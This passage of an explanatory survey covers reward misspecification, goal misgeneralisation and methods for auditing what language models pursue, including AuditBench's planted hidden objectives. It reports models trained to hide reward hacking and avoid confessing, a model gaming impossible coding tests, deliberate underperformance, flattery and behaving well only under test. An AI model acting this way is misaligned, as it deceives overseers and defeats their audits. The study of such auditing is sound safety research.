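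Developers can also make the reward pessimistic. They can train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower the reward where the models' scores disagree, since disagreement suggests that the data don't determine the right score. In a stricter version, the system plans for the worst plausible reward instead of the average, as the robot in inverse reward design did to avoid lava.

These two forms of caution can lead to different actions. Suppose a robot assigns a 99% chance to its owner not caring if it moves her belongings, and a 1% chance to her minding a lot. It can clean thoroughly by moving them, or clean around them.

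| | She doesn't care (99%) | She minds (1%) | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her belongings | 12 | −3 | 11.85 | 10.36 | −3 |
| Cleans around them | 6 | 3 | 5.97 | 5.67 | 3 |

A robot that subtracts a standard deviation from the expected reward moves the belongings, while one that plans for the worst case cleans around them. The worst-case robot gives up 6 points in 99 cases out of 100 to save 6 points in the remaining case. That trade would be worthwhile if the rare outcome were a broken heirloom worth thousands of points, but the worst-case rule makes the same choice whatever the odds. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on which rewards the designer considers plausible, and a long enough list of those rewards can make every useful action look unacceptable.

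Pessimism protects only against errors that make the candidate reward models' scores differ, so it does nothing about a bias they all share, such as scoring flattery too highly. Beigi and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, and add that running several can take a lot of compute for large language models.

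Caution also makes a reward harder to repair, because a pessimistic system avoids unfamiliar behaviour and so produces fewer examples of what might be wrong with its reward. Preference-Based Reward Repair deliberately lets the system try whatever still scores highly under the reward, then collects feedback on whether the result was good. Letting mistakes happen and then correcting them makes sense in a simulator, but a hospital could not learn about insulin that way.

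### How long to keep correcting

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of Under- vs Over-sculpting AGI Desires*, argues that developers can let a reward reshape a system's desires too much or too little. If the reshaping never stops, the desires fit the reward ever more closely, including its errors. If developers stop or restrict it, the desires depend on accidents of early training, and the system has to extend them to situations that no feedback has covered. His argument concerns hypothetical future systems, and he does not test it with an experiment.

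The experiments with simpler systems show both problems. The insulin policy got worse when training continued after the comparisons had stopped. The tomato-watering robot with a residual reward had plenty of further feedback but still never learned about half of its grid. Both failures came from feedback that didn't cover what the system was doing or should have been doing. This suggests that developers should continue training only while they are collecting informative new judgements, and it counts against fixing the amount of correction in advance.

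This advice doesn't fully resolve Byrnes's concern, because people may be unable to judge what a more capable system does, and extra rounds would then train it to satisfy their mistaken judgements. Stopping early avoids that but leaves in place every fault the judges haven't noticed yet. Which risk is greater depends on how good the judgements are compared with what the system has already learned, and none of these experiments measured that with human judges.

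## Does the trained model pursue the corrected objective, and can its behaviour show that?

A developer can fully correct a reward and still get a model that pursues something else, like the robot that learned to scrub under windows. In its training rooms, scrubbing there earned the same reward as removing dirt.

### Aims that earn the same reward

Langosco and colleagues introduced the idea of goal misgeneralisation to reinforcement learning in 2022. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, they showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment and use them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the reward was correct in training. This differs from incompetence because the agent pursues the wrong goal efficiently, whereas a robot that can't find its way around an unfamiliar room achieves very little.

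*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) produced the same failure in a language model. In its training questions, the correct answer was always option A. The labels, and therefore the reward, were correct, but the model learned to choose by position. Its written reasoning diverged from the option it selected, and the change carried over to kinds of questions absent from the training data. Shuffling the options would remove this particular ambiguity, but a developer would think to do that only if they suspected that position mattered.

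More varied training helps if the procedure gives enough weight to the cases that separate the two aims. Suppose 99 out of 100 training rooms have dirt under the window and one has dirt by the door. A tidy robot has a return of 9 in every room. A robot that only scrubs under windows gets 9 in 99 rooms and 0 in the other, so its average is 8.91. This is within 1% of the best possible average, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may produce the wrong robot. If the developer instead judges each robot by its largest regret in any room, the window scrubber does as badly as a robot that never moves, with a regret of 9. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In simulated grid worlds, the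 standard method of training on randomly varied environments led to the wrong goal. Methods that seek out high-regret environments were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires. With any of these methods, the set of possible rooms has to include one with dirt by the door.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's goal from the way it was trained. The researchers trained agents with more than 100 training pipelines and tested each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They note that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's final behaviour. Until such predictions are reliable, someone has to do the harder work of estimating the goal from the model itself, as the observer in the earlier sections tried to infer a person's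 objective from what she did.

### Objectives that show up during training

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, called checkpoints. Their method, Obj-Disco, describes the reward as a weighted sum of objectives in plain English, and it finds them one at a time:

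1. It compares the reward for each answer with the value that the objectives found so far predict, and picks prompts where the gap is large.
2. It gives a language model the answers to these prompts from successive checkpoints and asks for a description of the main trend.
3. It scores the answers on each proposed objective and keeps the proposal that closes most of the remaining gap.
4. It accepts this objective only if other language models, working from the description, give similar scores, and if the average score follows a predictable curve over training.

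They applied the method to a public reward model that was supposed to promote helpfulness. In one run, the objectives it found included more specific and clearer practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08).

To check such a list, the researchers trained a new model on the discovered objectives and scored it by the original reward:

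fit = average reward of the model trained on the discovered objectives / average reward of the model trained on the original reward

The fit was consistently above 90%, both for rewards the researchers built from three known objectives and for public reward models. Neither of two simpler methods consistently reached that level. However, the ratio doesn't subtract the model's score before training. If a model started at 0.70 and reached 0.80 on the original reward, objectives that didn't change the model at all would still have a fit of 0.70/0.80, or 88%. So a 90% fit doesn't mean the objectives explain 90% of what training changed.

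The result was more modest in a test with people. Participants read an answer from the originally trained model and picked the most similar of four other answers. They picked the Obj-Disco model's answer 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best rival method and 20.6% for the model before training. Random choice would give 25%, so the objectives capture some of what readers notice but miss much of it.

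The method is more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to look for. In 34 runs on the helpfulness reward, it reported a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time. A language model that was just given a random sample of answers and asked for objectives never reported one. A list of 15 objectives the researchers had prepared by hand revealed one in 44.1% of runs. A single run of the method could easily miss the problem, so an auditor should run it several times.

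Outsiders usually can't use Obj-Disco because developers rarely publish their checkpoints. Obj-Disco also explains the reward, which may differ from what the model has learned to pursue. For the model trained on questions whose answer was always A, "gives the correct answer" would account for every reward, even if the model had learned only to choose A.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

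Another approach treats the model's answers as demonstrations and infers a reward from them. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so the researchers knew what reward the method should recover. They paired non-toxic answers from the trained model with toxic ones from the model before training, and fitted a new reward to the pairs. If x is the score of the non-toxic answer minus the score of the toxic one, the penalty is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrong ranking adds twice as much penalty per point as a correct one removes.

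The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers then trained new models on these rewards and measured how likely those models were to produce toxic output.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| On the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
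| On the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is good evidence that the recovered reward works, but the larger model's result provides little evidence either way, because even the original reward hardly changed that model's behaviour.

Several different rewards fitted the same answers. The procedure produced a new reward after each of 60 passes, and Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight that classified about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. An auditor therefore can't tell from the answers what this particular model pursues. The researchers regard the variety as a strength, since a developer can choose whichever reward suits the task.

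*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from much the same group, uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the probabilities of possible rewards, updating them on five batches of answers in turn. After the first batch, many rewards were still plausible, and a model trained on their average learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. Training on averages from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did, without these behaviours.

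The distribution can narrow without becoming more accurate, though. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If it isn't, more data will only make the auditor more confident in the closest weighted sum, as in the tea example. The method also had more trouble with a reward based on helpfulness, which is a less clear-cut objective. It ranked only about 73% of pairs correctly, and a model eight times as large barely helped.

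These studies, like *IR³*, show that a recovered reward can resemble the one used in training. All of them assume that the model is good at getting what it pursues, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't confirm this. The studies also don't test whether their methods would detect a model that had learned some other aim. Researchers would need a model whose hidden aim they already know to test that.

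### Audits with planted objectives

In 2025, Marks and colleagues created such a model by giving a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking and training it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with tools for prompting it and for interpreting its internal workings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who already know the objective can't repeat the audit. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

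AuditBench replaces the teams with a program, so researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. It contains 56 versions of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One used answers with the confessions removed, and the other also penalised the original confessions.

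The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most versions of the test, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of tool and target.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Another model writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
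| Assisted user sampling | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The target has to continue from given opening words | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes to the target's internal activity push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques did no better than ordinary chat unless another model wrote varied prompts. The investigator often neglected these techniques, and it never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

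Some tools did harm by producing convincing false leads. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead. Even good evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing programs that merely reproduced the expected test results. A tool that reads internal features showed that the model represented the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

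The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had not been penalised for confessing. In the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had been penalised for confessing, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

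### From planted objectives to real ones

Success on a planted objective shows that a tool can find one kind of hidden aim, but not how often it would find one that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's internal activity, which may make it easier to find than one that developed diffusely. But they also trained their models to hide the behaviour, and a fault from ordinary training might be easy to see. The investigator reliably found flattery, for example, just by chatting with the model.

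In AuditBench there is always something to find, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A real auditor doesn't know whether a hidden objective exists or which of ten suspicions to believe. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to 4.5%. If it detects only 22%, the probability falls only to 8%, so the developer learns very little.

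A different method may detect an intention that never shows up as bad behaviour. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a chatbot hidden instructions to want secretly to harm the user but to act helpful, harmless and honest, because the situation offered no opportunity for harm. He removed any answer that looked suspicious. He then took a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant, and calculated how probable it made each answer after two different introductions:

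evidence = ln(probability after "the assistant secretly wants to harm the user") − ln(probability after a neutral introduction)

A single answer provides little evidence, so the method adds up the evidence from 30. The secretly harmful chatbot's set of answers had a higher total than an ordinary chatbot's set in 94% of comparisons. When Amram directly asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which instructions had produced the answers, it did no better than chance (48%).

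The method only compares explanations that the auditor has already thought of. Given 30 answers and six candidate instructions, it picked the right instruction 56% of the time, against 17% by chance. A general description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" also matched a chatbot that Amram had openly told to love owls. The intentions in these tests came from instructions, which may leave clearer traces than training does. Amram cites 2026 work by Lamerton and Roger in which audits based only on a model's outputs largely failed to find a narrow secret loyalty instilled by training.

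### Whether there is a stable objective to find

Amram's experiments also complicate the search for a model's objective, because the same trained network behaved as though it had a different intention each time he changed its instructions. He interprets this with the persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues described in 2026. According to this theory, a language model first learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. If so, an objective may belong to a character, and a different prompt could bring out another character with other aims. The results support one prediction of the theory, that base models contain information about these intentions, but they don't establish the rest.

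In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined how consistently a model pursues a goal stated explicitly in its prompt. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid whose whole layout it could see. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

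A useless key had more effect. The model always fetched the key first when a locked door blocked the way. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that the model valued keys.

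A model can also make a wrong move because it has a wrong belief about the grid. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares and located the agent and the goal approximately, but recovered the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Many of these errors may therefore have occurred because the model represented the grid inaccurately, not because it failed to pursue the goal, although with only four possible moves, some would match by chance.

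The reconstruction contains errors. About 87% of the model's moves were correct on the real grid, but only 82.5% were correct on the reconstructed one. Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Altering the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's choices, and the researchers had to alter all layers at once to change them. Arghal and colleagues accept that they haven't established a causal link between these representations and behaviour.

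None of this rules out stable objectives in language models, but it casts doubt on whether a single reward function can summarise what a model pursues. Arghal and colleagues think it unlikely that language models meet the conditions that Amin and Singh's maze experiments require, such as always acting optimally. A developer can still ask what a model tends to do with particular instructions, users and tools. The answer may be a list of tendencies that hold only in some circumstances, and retuning would then have to correct them one by one.

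### Behaviour under observation

Any estimate from behaviour assumes that the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. The estimate can be wrong even without deception. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. The estimate can also be wrong because the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals. More tests of the same kind wouldn't expose a model that behaves well only when tested, because it would pass them all.

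One behaviour in AuditBench shows how a narrow range of tests can miss a fault. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When it had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up that clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models without the penalty for confessing.
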